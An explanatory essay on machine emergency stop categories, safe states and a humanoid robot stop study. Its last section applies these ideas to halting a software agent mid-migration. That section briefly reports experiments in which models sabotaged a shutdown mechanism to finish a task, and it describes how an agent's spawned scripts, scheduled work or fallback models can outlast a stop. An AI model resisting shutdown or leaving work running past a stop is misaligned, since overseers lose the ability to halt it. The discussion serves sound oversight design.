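# Emergency stop categories and three-position enabling devices: how machines are stopped, and what carries over to software agents

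## Machine hazards, control systems and the standards that govern stopping

Machine safety is the branch of engineering that aims to keep machinery from injuring the people who run, clean and repair it. Much of it concerns what may trigger a stop, how the moving parts come to rest, and what a person has to do before the machine moves again. International standards cover these questions in detail for factory machines. Developers of software agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, now face similar questions with far fewer settled answers.

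### A robot cell and its parts

Take a robot arm that lifts iron castings off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet, inside a steel fence with one gate. An electric motor turns each of the arm's joints. Engineers call such a motor a machine actuator, meaning a part that turns energy into motion. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known by its number, ISO 13850, and devoted entirely to emergency stops, also counts solenoids and hydraulic cylinders as actuators. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies.)

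Each motor gets its current from a drive, a box of power electronics. A controller, an industrial computer, runs the stacking program and sends the drives a target position for every joint many times a second. Each joint also has a brake that clamps the shaft when power is lost, to keep the arm from sagging under its own weight.

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and this cell has several. The arm can hit a person or crush them against the fence, the belt can catch a sleeve, the gripper can drop a casting on someone's foot, and the cabinets contain live mains voltage. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. A fence around the arm reduces the risk because people can no longer wander into its reach, but the hazard is the same because the arm is just as heavy and fast.

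The fence, the switch on the gate and the light curtain are all safeguards. The light curtain is a row of infrared beams across the gap where the conveyor passes through the fence. When somebody opens the gate, the switch changes state, a safety controller detects the change, and the arm stops. A stop triggered by a safeguard is called a protective stop, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing the red button beside the gate.

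Both chains have an input, processing and an output, and both perform what ISO calls a safety function, a function "whose failure can result in an immediate increase of risk(s)". If the gate switch fails, a moving arm may hit the next person through the gate, whereas if the counter that tallies castings fails, the factory loses track of its stock.

### The order in which designers reduce risk

ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment and risk reduction, sets out three steps that designers follow in order to reduce a machine's risks. First, they make the design safer, with measures such as a slower arm, rounded edges, or a pallet station placed so that nobody needs to reach inside. Second, they reduce the remaining risk with safeguards, such as the fence and the gate switch, and add complementary measures. The emergency stop is the best known of these, and others let rescuers free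 a trapped person or let a mechanic lock off the power. Third, they address the risk that still remains with warnings, training and the manual.

The measures are ordered from least to most dependent on someone doing the right thing at the right moment. A slower arm protects a careless worker as well as a careful one. The gate switch protects anyone who uses the gate, unless someone has taped the switch down. An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger, reaches a button and presses it in time. If a bystander takes one second to react, an arm moving at 2 metres a second travels 2 metres in that time.

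Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures". Installing many emergency stop buttons therefore does not allow a cell builder to leave out the fence.

### Types of standard, and the ones that matter for stopping

Machinery standards come in three types. Type A standards give basic concepts and principles for all machinery, and ISO 12100 is the only one. Type B standards, such as ISO 13850, cover one safety aspect (for example, safety distances or surface temperature) or one kind of safeguard across a wide range of machines. Type C standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, give detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines.

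Where a type C standard differs from a type A or B standard, the type C standard takes precedence. This is because a committee writing for all machinery has to cover presses, packaging lines and cranes with the same wording, whereas a robot committee knows how a robot arm moves, who programs it and how people get hurt. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, limits this precedence to machines that a manufacturer has designed and built according to the type C standard. The general standards still apply to points the type C standard doesn't cover.

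ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, in any machine and with any technology. It grades them by performance level, from a to e, and each level is a band of probabilities of dangerous failure per hour. The bands run from just under 1 in 10,000 at the weak end of level a to 1 in 100 million at the strong end of level e. The boundary between d and e is 1 in 10 million, or about one dangerous failure a year among 1,100 cells running day and night. The designer derives the required level from a risk assessment. For robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 goes further by sorting them into two classes and tying functional safety requirements to the class.

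ISO 10218 has two parts, and both apply to the running example. Part 1 covers the arm as it leaves the robot maker, which the law treats as "partly completed machinery" because an arm with no gripper, fence or task is not yet a working machine. Part 2 covers the cell, including its conveyor, gate and light curtain, and so applies mostly to the integrator who assembles it. The series applies only to workplaces that exclude the public and whose operators are working adults. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that Part 1 grew from 38 defined terms to 81. The 2025 edition also adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates rules for people and robots sharing a space, which ISO had published separately in 2016.

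ISO 13850 applies to machines driven by any form of energy, except hand-held and hand-operated machines and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. For electrical equipment, it refers designers to IEC 60204-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical matters. The consolidated text of that standard, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), covers a machine's electrical equipment from the point where the supply connects. IEC 60204-1 also defines the three stop categories, which differ in whether and when power is removed from the actuators.

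IEC 60947-5-8, *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020), is the narrowest of these standards. It sets requirements and tests for the three-position switch inside an enabling device, a control that permits machine motion only while a person holds it in a set position. Robot programmers carry one when they have to stand inside the fence. Other standards cover the rest of the device and emergency stop buttons.

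Most of these texts are under revision somewhere, though in October 2026 the editions in force are still the older ones:

- **ISO 13850:** the third edition, from ISO (2015), remains in force. ISO opened a periodical review of it in October 2025.
- **IEC 60204-1:** the sixth edition dates from 2016, with an amendment of 2021. A project page for the seventh, IEC's *Safety of machinery*, shows that the committee draft cleared its stage in February 2026. Europe uses a modified version, which DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German edition, identifies as the 2018 text with an amendment of 2025.
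- **IEC 60947-5-8:** the second edition, of 2020, replaced one from 2006.
- **ISO 10218:** both parts date from 2025.
- **ISO 13849-1:** the fourth edition dates from 2023. The draft now in circulation, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, is for Part 2, on design and validation.

ISO 12100 has had the most difficult revision. According to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a regularly updated article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, the second draft failed its vote at the end of 2025 and a third came out in August 2026. The third draft mentions artificial intelligence in its scope and lists "unintended self-developing behaviour" of AI among the machine states that a designer has to consider. IBF Solutions still considers the revision essentially editorial and says it gives no specific guidance on AI or cyberattack.

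### What gives the standards legal weight

In the European Union, standards are voluntary but have legal effect. The Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, sets fairly general essential health and safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine, and the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, supply the technical detail. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, the standard is harmonised, and manufacturers who follow it gain a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers (Product Compliance Institute, *EU*, 2025). Manufacturers may use another solution, but they must then show that it meets the law.

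*Emergency stop and emergency switching off, Not-Aus vs. Not-Halt*, a guide from the switchgear maker Eaton, lists the European versions of ISO 12100, IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850 among the standards harmonised under the Directive. The Commission still amends the list, as in a 2026 decision reported by the trade news site Packaging Gateway.

Europe has adopted the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, although Hartmann and colleagues describe it as an international document without mandatory regional endorsement. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British printing, reproduces the European standard EN ISO 10218-1, dated March 2025, which supersedes the European edition of 2011. Harmonisation is a separate step from adoption, and the presumption of conformity depends on the standard's reference appearing in the Official Journal.

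Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 repeals the Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Unlike the Directive, it binds directly, without national laws to implement it. The presumption of conformity remains, and a draft request from the European Commission to the standards bodies cites Article 20(1) of the Regulation for it. The list of harmonised standards does not carry over automatically, however, so the delay to ISO 12100 matters. The Commission had asked for a standard on general risk reduction by 20 January 2026, but no new edition had appeared by then. In September 2026 Certifico, an Italian compliance consultancy, warned that the Regulation might begin to apply with no type A standard to refer to, and suggested that the Commission could cite the 2010 edition in the meantime.

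Machines that contain AI will get most of their rules from the Machinery Regulation. The EU's AI Act has its own stop requirement, but an amendment of July 2026 left only a few of the Act's provisions applying directly to AI-enabled machinery, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect from August 2028.

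American federal law places the duty for machine safety mainly on employers rather than manufacturers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces it, has no regulation specific to industrial robots. Two voluntary standards supply much of the detail. NFPA 79, from the National Fire Protection Association, covers the electrical equipment of industrial machinery, as IEC 60204-1 does elsewhere. ANSI R15.06 is the American adoption of ISO 10218. Its publisher, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), also sells the 2025 ISO text to American customers, according to *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* in the trade magazine Control Design.

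Neither standard binds a company by itself. OSHA can use them as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard, and a purchase contract or a local code can make them compulsory.

### A software agent and its parts

Suppose a small company gives an agent the job of moving its customer records from an old database to a new one, switching the website over, and deleting the old copy. The agent can also send payments, because the old system overcharged some customers and the company wants to refund them as their records move.

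The core of the agent is a model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot delete a table or move money. The harness is ordinary software that feeds the model its instructions and the history of the job, then acts on its output. When the output contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to use with it, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the model's next step. A tool call might query the old database or refund 40 euros to a particular customer. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. A migration may take hundreds of these steps over several hours, with nobody watching most of them.

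Tools work because other systems accept credentials, such as passwords, keys and access tokens, as proof of authority. The database server checks the password on a connection but cannot reliably determine whether a person, a script or a model chose the command that follows. Often only the harness holds the credentials, but an agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer may be able to read them from a file, copy them elsewhere or use them to create new ones. The agent's possible effects therefore depend on every credential within its reach, and these may allow much more than the migration needs.

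Each action with an outside effect also has a commit point, the moment after which the tool that caused the effect can no longer undo it. The term comes from databases, where a program can open a transaction, change ten thousand rows and then either commit the changes or roll them back. After the commit, it can no longer roll them back. If the agent copies two million records in batches of ten thousand, it passes 200 commit points.

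Some commit points are easy to miss. In the MySQL database, a command that changes a table's structure automatically commits the open transaction, whereas PostgreSQL, another database, lets a program roll back most such changes.

A refund reaches its commit point when the bank accepts the order. The payment tool can cancel the refund while it is a draft, but after the commit point, recovering the money takes a new request that the customer or the bank may refuse. Deleting the old database is the most serious commit point in the job, because until then the company can still point its website back at the old records. An administrator might restore last night's backup, but that takes a different tool, and the backup would lack any changes made after it ran.

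## The three stop categories

When someone opens the gate of a robot cell, the arm has to stop. The drives can use the motors to brake it, or they can cut the current and leave the rest to friction and the mechanical brakes. IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by this choice and by whether the motors keep their power after the machine has stopped.

### What the categories mean

The standard, as reproduced by the French drive and switchgear maker Schneider Electric, defines stop category 0 as "stopping by immediate removal of power to the machine actuators". Category 1 is a controlled stop in which the actuators have power available until they stop, and then lose it. Category 2 is "a controlled stop with power left available to the machine actuators".

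A stop is "controlled" if the actuators have electrical power while the machine slows down, and "uncontrolled" if the machine slows down because the actuators have lost power. Whether they have power after the machine has stopped does not affect this classification.

| Stop category | Power while the machine slows | Power after standstill | Kind of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off | uncontrolled |
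| 1 | on | off | controlled |
| 2 | on | on | controlled |

Categories 1 and 2 are therefore equally controlled and differ only once the machine has stopped. No category covers a machine that loses power while slowing and regains it at standstill. Such a machine would energise its motors without anyone having asked for motion, just when people were likely to walk up to it.

An uncontrolled stop can still use brakes. In the robot cell, the joint brakes bring the arm to rest quickly after a category 0 stop. The 2006 edition of ISO 13850 allowed braking as required in category 0 stops. It also counted mechanical disconnection, such as opening a clutch, as category 0. This is useful for machines driven by a spinning shaft, because they may have no current to cut.

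The stop category does not determine the path a machine takes as it stops. In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, taken from a robot manual. If the program was steering the arm around a post, the arm may hit the post. According to the same manual, the robot stays on its path in a category 1 stop, but this is not true of every robot. Some makers offer two versions of category 1, and only one of them keeps to the path.

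Manuals can be confusing because ISO 13849-1 also uses the word "category", for the structure of a safety circuit (B and 1 to 4, with more redundancy and checking in the higher categories). For example, ABB's *Product manual* (2018) for its IRC5 robot controller describes safety inputs that are category 3 in this sense and trigger category 0 or 1 stops.

### How drives carry out the categories

Machines traditionally cut power to a motor with a contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. Modern drives can do this internally. IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for safety functions in drives, names the functions that correspond to the stop categories. The 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1 added requirements on one of them, safe torque off, according to its foreword in the preview from the standards seller Accuris.

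Safe torque off (STO) stops the drive from supplying torque-producing energy to the motor. The supply voltage stays connected to the drive, but the power transistors stop switching, so the motor has no rotating field to follow. A Schneider Electric product guide explains that this gives a category 0 stop without external contactors, which lowers the cost and shortens the response time. The guide warns that STO is meant to help prevent an unintended start and does not slow a motor that is already turning. The axis coasts, and the machine may need external brakes if gravity or another force acts on the axis. The cabinet also stays live, so an electrician still has to isolate it.

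Safe stop 1 (SS1), the drive version of category 1, brakes the motor and then applies safe torque off. Safe stop 2 (SS2), the drive version of category 2, brakes the motor in the same way but ends in a safe operating stop (SOS). In an SOS, the motor keeps its power and holds its position against outside forces, while the safety part of the drive checks that the motor does not move by more than a set amount. If it does, the drive can apply safe torque off.

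Robot makers don't always use the names consistently. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes the company's category 2 stops as SS1 or SS2, although SS1 ordinarily ends with the torque off. An integrator therefore has to look up what the motors actually do.

Unlike a category 0 stop, a category 1 stop relies on braking under power, which usually comes from the ordinary controller and drive. These may be the parts that have failed. According to Schneider Electric's guide, such braking is "not safety-relevant, nor monitored" and will not work as intended after a power cut or an internal error. Designers therefore put the removal of power on a separate, safety-rated path.

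The simplest such path is a timer. When somebody opens the gate, the safety controller commands the drive to brake and simultaneously starts a safety-rated clock. If the axis needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the designer might set the clock to 0.5 seconds. When that time is up, the safety controller applies safe torque off, whether or not the axis has stopped. This keeps the axis at rest if the braking worked and ends the powered motion if it failed. ABB's IRC5 controller removes power from the drive units after about one second, while the robot manual on ManualsLib gives the cutoff as one second or the moment the robot stands still.

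A better and more expensive method is to monitor the braking ramp. The safety part of the drive calculates how fast the axis should be moving at each moment of the stop and compares this with the measured speed. If the axis is moving too fast, the drive cuts the torque immediately instead of waiting for a timer to run out. IEC 61800-5-2 calls the timed version SS1-t and the monitored version SS1-r. A machine's documentation should show which version it has, because the two behave very differently after a fault.

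### A stopping distance worked through

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A carriage runs along a horizontal rail at 1.5 m/s. The motor is unaffected for the first 0.1 seconds after somebody interrupts a light curtain. The carriage has no mechanical brake. Friction slows it at 1 m/s² when it coasts, and its drive can slow it at 5 m/s².

The carriage covers 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m during the reaction time in every case. It then travels a further v²/2a as it slows from speed v at a steady deceleration a.

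- With a category 0 stop it coasts, and covers 0.15 + 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 1.275 m.
- With a category 1 stop that works as intended, it covers 0.15 + 1.5²/(2 × 5) = 0.375 m.
- With a category 1 stop in which the braking fails, the carriage runs on at full speed for 0.5 seconds until the timer cuts the power, and coasts after that. It covers 0.15 + 0.75 + 1.125 = 2.025 m.

When the controller works, a category 1 stop takes less than a third of the distance of a category 0 stop. If the controller fails, the category 1 stop is longer than category 0 by the speed multiplied by the timer setting, here 0.75 m. A designer can shorten the timer, but the drive needs 0.3 seconds to brake, and even with the timer set to 0.3 seconds the carriage would travel 1.725 m after a failure. With ABB's delay of one second, it would travel 2.775 m.

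Ramp monitoring removes most of the extra stopping distance. If the drive detects within 0.1 seconds that the carriage is not slowing, the distance falls to 1.425 m, 15 cm more than in a category 0 stop.

The failed case could also be worse than in the example, because a faulty drive might speed the carriage up. If the carriage accelerated at 1 m/s² for the half second before the timer runs out, it would reach 2 m/s and travel about 3 m in all.

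With a spring-loaded brake that slowed the carriage by 4 m/s² whenever the power went off, the category 0 stop would take only 0.43 m, nearly as short as the controlled stop, and would not depend on the drive. The failed category 1 stop would take 1.18 m. Robot arms already have such brakes, which is one reason they can use category 0 for emergencies without running on for metres.

Yearly scrap can be estimated from the stopping distance when the stop works normally, because it does so nearly every time. To place a fence or light curtain, the designer has to consider how likely the failure is and whether a person could be standing between 0.375 m and 2.025 m when it happens. A well-monitored drive can make the failure rare enough to plan around the shorter distance, but a timer behind an ordinary drive gives much less reason to do so.

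### Which categories an emergency stop may use

IEC 60204-1 requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, and the machine builder chooses between them based on a risk assessment. *Emergency stop considerations*, part of a manual from the Danish motor maker JVL, sets out this rule from the European edition of the standard. Control Design, describing the American categories, also reports that an emergency stop cannot be category 2.

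According to Control Design, category 1 suits machines with a lot of inertia, such as printing presses and machining centres, where a sudden loss of power would damage the machine or put people at risk. The magazine recommends category 0 if the machine is on fire, which makes sense because current in a burning cabinet is part of the hazard.

Category 2 is unsuitable as an emergency stop because it relies on the control system for as long as the stop lasts. People often press the red button because the machine is moving in a way nobody intended, and the controller is then a likely cause. A category 1 stop relies on the controller for only half a second or so before a timer cuts power to the motors. In a category 2 stop the motors stay live, even while people climb in to free a colleague, and a single fault in the drive could set the arm moving again.

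Category 2 is excluded from emergency stops because a safe operating stop leaves torque available, and its monitoring can cut that torque only after the axis begins to move. With safe torque off, there is no torque to start the motion. An engineer could reasonably object that the monitoring is safety-rated and can be built to a high performance level, but it would still act only after motion had begun. The exclusion also causes little inconvenience, since emergency stops should be rare and a slow restart is acceptable.

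Some practitioners report that CSA C22.2 No. 301, Canada's national standard for industrial electrical machinery, makes an exception and accepts category 2 for an emergency stop in certain circumstances. This is unconfirmed, and a builder who wants to rely on it should check the standard's text first.

Category 2 is common outside emergencies. A hydraulic machine may need its oil to keep circulating, and a machinist may want to nudge a stopped axis a few millimetres by hand, which requires a live drive. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, limits category 2 to changes of operating mode, but the category is used more widely in practice. Collaborative robots, for example, use it for protective stops many times a day, when a person steps close and then steps away.

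By default, ABB and Universal Robots both set the emergency stop to cut power sooner than the protective stop. ABB's controller ships with its emergency stop set to category 0 and its protective stops set to category 1. On a Universal Robots UR10e arm, the emergency stop is a category 1 stop that keeps the arm on its path, and the safeguard stop, the company's name for a protective stop, is category 2.

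### Collision forces under different stops

The carriage in the worked example had a long way to travel, but when a robot has already touched somebody, a few centimetres determine how hard it presses. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, recorded 2,250 collisions between robots and a force gauge.

The team covered parts of three robot arms with AIRSKIN, a commercial cushion filled with slightly pressurised air. When something presses on the cushion, the pressure rises and the sensor sends the robot a stop signal. The researchers wired that signal to different inputs so that the same contact could trigger different stops. They also ran the tests with the cushion in place but disconnected, and with no cushion. Two of the researchers worked for the Austrian company that makes AIRSKIN, but the team published its data.

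The gauge imitated the back of a hand, where ISO's 2016 rules for people and robots sharing a space allow a force of 280 newtons during the first half second and 140 newtons after that. In some tests the gauge was set against a fixed surface, as if the robot had pinned the hand to a table, and in others it could slide away.

On the UR10e, with the hand pinned, the researchers compared average peak forces with those of the bare arm at the same safety preset:

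| What the cushion triggered | Change in peak force |
|---|---|
| Nothing (cushion only) | −6% |
| Safeguard stop (category 2) | −10% |
| Emergency stop (category 1, path-keeping) | −56% |

Reaction times were similar for the two stops, so the difference came from what the arm did after it began to stop. In Svarny and colleagues' tests, the arm stayed within the force limits at speeds up to 0.45 or 0.5 m/s with the emergency stop, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 m/s with the safeguard stop. ISO's formula would have allowed 0.13 m/s.

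After a safeguard stop the arm bounced back and released the gauge, but after the harder emergency stop it stayed in place and kept pressing. The remaining force was well under 140 newtons, but a person with a pinned hand would still need somebody to free them.

The second arm, a KUKA LBR iiwa, could perform both category 0 and category 1 stops on a signal from the cushion. When the arm's own collision detection was set to trigger category 1, a category 0 stop from the cushion cut the peak force by 67% and a category 1 stop cut it by 34%. The cushion alone cut it by 26%. When the arm's own detection triggered category 0, the two reductions were much closer, at 40% and 35%.

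The category 0 stop gave the lowest forces here, although it did worse in the worked example unless the drive failed. This is probably because the iiwa's joints brake as hard as they can when the power goes off, whereas only friction slowed the carriage. The category describes when the power goes off, while the machine's brakes, mass and drives determine how fast it stops.

Two results limit the finding. When the gauge could slide away, the peak force was the same whether or not the cushion triggered a stop, because the impact ended before any stop could take effect. On the third robot, a KUKA Cybertech weighing about 255 kg, category 1 produced lower forces than category 2 at low speeds, but at one of the two test positions category 2 produced the lower forces above 0.3 m/s. The team took only one measurement per setting on that robot to avoid damaging it, so the reversal could be due to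 chance.

AIRSKIN's maker recommends against connecting the cushion to category 0 because frequent hard stops could damage the robot. If people often trigger a stop by accident, the machine has to be able to withstand it repeatedly.

### Safe states, and machines that need their power

A safe state is the condition that a system must reach and keep so that it no longer endangers anyone. The stop category describes only what happens to the power as the machine stops. The distinction matters little for a conveyor belt, which doesn't move when its motor is off. But some machines become dangerous in a new way when they lose power, which the stop categories don't account for.

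ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous movements "in an appropriate manner, without creating additional hazards". A note lists ways of doing this, including the choice of stop category, the rate of deceleration and a set order for shutting things down.

#### A vertical axis

In a lift table or the shoulder joint of the robot arm with a casting in its gripper, the motor holds the load up. If a category 0 stop removes the torque and nothing else holds the load, it falls 5 cm in the first tenth of a second and 1.2 m in the first half second.

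The usual remedy is a brake like those on the robot's joints, which a spring closes and current holds open. If the brake takes a tenth of a second to close and the torque disappears at the same instant as the brake's current, the load drops 5 cm and is moving at about 1 m/s when the brake catches it, which is enough to crush a finger. A category 1 stop prevents this by keeping the motor powered until the brake has closed, then removing the torque. If the controller fails to do this, the timer cuts the power and the spring still closes the brake, but the load drops 5 cm.

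The safe state for a vertical axis is therefore brake closed and torque off. Once there it needs no electricity and no working software.

#### A magnetic chuck

A surface grinder often holds its steel workpiece with a magnetic chuck, an electromagnet in the table. If an emergency stop cut power to the whole machine, the chuck would release the workpiece while the heavy grinding wheel was still spinning, and the wheel could throw it across the workshop.

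Under ISO 13850, magnetic chucks and braking devices may have to keep running during an emergency stop so that the stop does not impair other safety functions. Category 0 concerns power to the machine actuators, and a chuck is not an actuator because it holds something still. The builder can therefore keep the chuck energised in a category 0 stop while cutting power to the wheel and table at once.

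No stop circuit can keep the chuck energised during a power cut in the building. The builder needs either a battery or a chuck with permanent magnets, which grips without current and uses electricity only to release. Permanent magnets give the grinder a safe state that doesn't depend on a power supply.

Control Design describes a related case in cold mills, which roll metal sheet under high tension. A hard stop without power leaves the tension in the sheet, which may then snap. A category 1 stop lets the drives reduce the tension along a set ramp before they lose power.

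In each of these machines, power is useful or even necessary during the stop, but engineers have found something that takes over when the power is gone, such as a spring, a permanent magnet or a slack sheet. The hardest case is a machine with no known substitute for power.

### The walking humanoid

A two-legged robot stays upright because its controller continually moves its joints to keep it balanced. Cutting the power while it is walking makes it fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a study at Siemens in Princeton.

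The researchers call a machine fail-passive if it reaches its safe state by losing power, and they argue that the standards for machine stops and control systems assume every machine is fail-passive. A humanoid needs an "active safe state", a balanced standstill that lasts only as long as its sensors, software, motors and battery keep working. They call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap" and say it is why nobody can yet certify a walking humanoid's stop from end to end.

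#### Locating the gap

To show where the difficulty lies, the team built a small production cell around a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid, which picked up and put down a one-inch cube at stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the 3 m by 1.5 m cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When somebody crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop button, a safety controller sent a wireless stop message to a program on the robot's own computer, which told the walking software to halt.

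The argument then compares the humanoid cell with an ordinary emergency stop, for which Siemens publishes a worked example. The ordinary stop has a button, a safety controller and two contactors that cut the power. Engineers can calculate the failure probability of each part, and the example reaches performance level e. The humanoid cell has similar equipment for detecting the person and deciding to stop, but in place of the two contactors it has a wireless message, an ordinary computer and the robot maker's proprietary balancing software, for which nobody has a failure probability. Known methods can assess everything up to the decision to stop, so the gap has to lie in the robot's own reaction.

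This locates the problem convincingly, but the claim about the standards is too broad. The standards clearly allow for stopped machines that may need electricity. Category 2 stops keep the power on by definition, IEC 61800-5-2 has a function for holding a motor still under power, and ISO 13850 allows for chucks that must stay energised. The humanoid differs because it has no fallback. A spring brake holds the vertical axis if the drive fails, but a humanoid with one foot in the air would topple even if every joint locked.

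#### Why the stop itself can cause a fall

For most machines, a faster stop is safer, within limits of wear. But Ding and colleagues point out that a biped can fall if it stops too abruptly, because the jolt can exceed what its balance controller can correct.

How quickly a walking robot can halt also depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the ground, it has a wide base and can slow down promptly. If the stop message arrives while one leg is swinging, the robot generally has to finish placing that foot before it can stand still. The minimum stopping time therefore changes during the stride, and a designer has to plan for the longest.

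In the study, bringing the robot to a balanced standstill took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, longer than all the other delays combined. The light curtain takes 11 milliseconds to respond, the input module up to 10, the safety controller up to 40, and the robot's receiving program up to 20. The wireless link took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and a watchdog stops the robot if no valid message arrives within 192 milliseconds.

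The team estimates a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with the measured wireless delay. Using the watchdog's full 192 milliseconds instead gives nearly 1.3 seconds.

ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, converts a stopping time into a distance. The light curtain has to stand at least S = K × T + C from the hazard, where K is 1.6 m/s for a walking person, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. When T is 1.1 seconds, K × T alone is 1.76 m, more than the depth of the cell. For the carriage in the worked example, a working category 1 stop takes 0.4 seconds, so K × T is 0.64 m. The humanoid may also be walking towards the curtain, which adds its speed to the person's. The researchers limit this by restricting where the robot may walk and how fast, and they don't claim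 that their distance is certified.

They did test the outcome of one kind of stop. They broke the wireless link in four ways, three times each: switching off the access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its cable, and halting the safety controller. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never toppled. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are few. If the trials were independent, a true fall rate as high as 22% would still produce twelve clean stops about one time in twenty. The team has left full stopping-distance curves and longer reliability runs for a later study.

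A robot that stops in balance must also stay balanced, because a sensor dropout, a software fault or a push could make it fall ten minutes later, while somebody is working beside it. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting the robot's walking speed and using physical safeguards against falls. They also mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability, but such a statistical prediction doesn't provide the guarantee that certification requires.

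#### What category the humanoid's stop belongs to

Ding and colleagues rule out category 0 for their stop, which they describe as "tentatively resembling Stop Category 1". They say a firm classification would require testing the robot's internal behaviour and knowing whether and when the power eventually goes off.

Under the definitions in IEC 60204-1, category 2 looks like a better fit than category 1, which ends with the power off. This robot ends its stop standing, with its motors working to keep it upright, and the study describes the power as available both to achieve and to hold the stop. Unless something later removes that power, this is a controlled stop with power left available, as in category 2.

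Category 2 is acceptable for the light curtain's protective stop if the monitoring is good enough. But the red button in the cell triggers the same standing halt, and an emergency stop may not be category 2. On this reading, the cell has no emergency stop in the sense of IEC 60204-1, although the button looks like one and works as the researchers intended.

The robot could instead sit or kneel into a pose that it can hold without power before switching off its motors. That would be a true category 1 stop. Ding and colleagues did not build it, and it would take longer than the halt they timed. It would also lose the protection that makes category 1 acceptable on other machines. On the carriage, a timer cuts the power if the braking fails, and at worst the carriage travels some extra distance. The same timer would make a humanoid fall if it failed to kneel in time.

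## Applying the stop categories to a software agent

The stop categories depend on power to the machine's actuators. A software agent has no actuators, so applying the categories to it requires a substitute for that power. The candidates are the model's output, the harness, the servers that run the model, the network, the electricity supply and the credentials. They are easiest to compare by applying them all to the same job.

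### A job to stop

The company migrating its customer records has already switched its website to the new database when somebody finds a mistake. The old system stored balances in euros and the new one expects cents, so a customer with 45 euros now sees 45 cents.

The agent writes a script that multiplies all 10,000 balances by 100, and the harness starts it. The script opens its own connection to the database and works through the rows in order, in batches of 500, at 100 rows a second. It also sends 40-euro refunds, about one a second, to customers whom the old system overcharged. After 62 seconds, with 6,200 rows changed, an employee notices that the refunds are going to the wrong people and wants everything to stop.

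At that moment the script has finished twelve batches and is 200 rows into the thirteenth. If nobody intervenes, it will finish in 38 seconds. These numbers are illustrative.

### Six places to cut

The employee could type a message telling the agent to stop. The model receives it at its next step and may then produce no further tool calls, but the script runs without input from the model and carries on. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out that conventional measures against the program around the model, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection, work whatever the model produces. An instruction to the model is weaker because it is only one of the inputs that affect the model's output. Perez cites experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task.

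Killing the harness is more effective, because without it nothing acts on the model's output and the agent can take no new steps. But the script may keep running, because on most systems a program can continue after the program that started it has stopped. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, a design proposal from Australia's science agency CSIRO, Lu (2026) points out that any agent's work may continue in this way if the agent has delegated it to other agents, scheduled it for later or launched it as a separate program. Killing the harness can even start new work, as in Lu's example of a program configured to begin a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent.

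A stop at the model's servers prevents new decisions, and only the firm that runs the servers can make it. Perez recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers because it had no way to apply a US export-control order by nationality. A stop that broad also interrupts every other agent running on the model, many of them in the middle of work for other customers. The stop does not affect the script, and a harness with a second model configured as a fallback may switch to that model. The company can get the same effect on its own agent alone by cutting the link between its harness and the model.

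Blocking the network around the agent's computer stops the script from changing balances and sending refunds, but programs on that computer keep running, and the bank still pays the refunds it has accepted. If a firewall silently drops the traffic, the database server can't distinguish a dead connection from an idle one. Under Linux's default settings, it may wait more than two hours before closing the connection, and the 200 rows of the unfinished batch can stay locked until then. Killing the script avoids this because the operating system then closes the connection, which notifies the database immediately.

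Electricity is the literal equivalent of a machine's power, but cutting it is a poor way to stop an agent. Switching off the computer that runs the harness and the script ends both, but the database and the bank's systems run on other computers with their own power supply. The database server is again left with a silent connection. If the agent runs in a cloud data centre, nobody at the company can unplug the computer, and the cloud provider's software may restart the work on another machine. Switching off the database server would stop the changes, but it would also take down the website.

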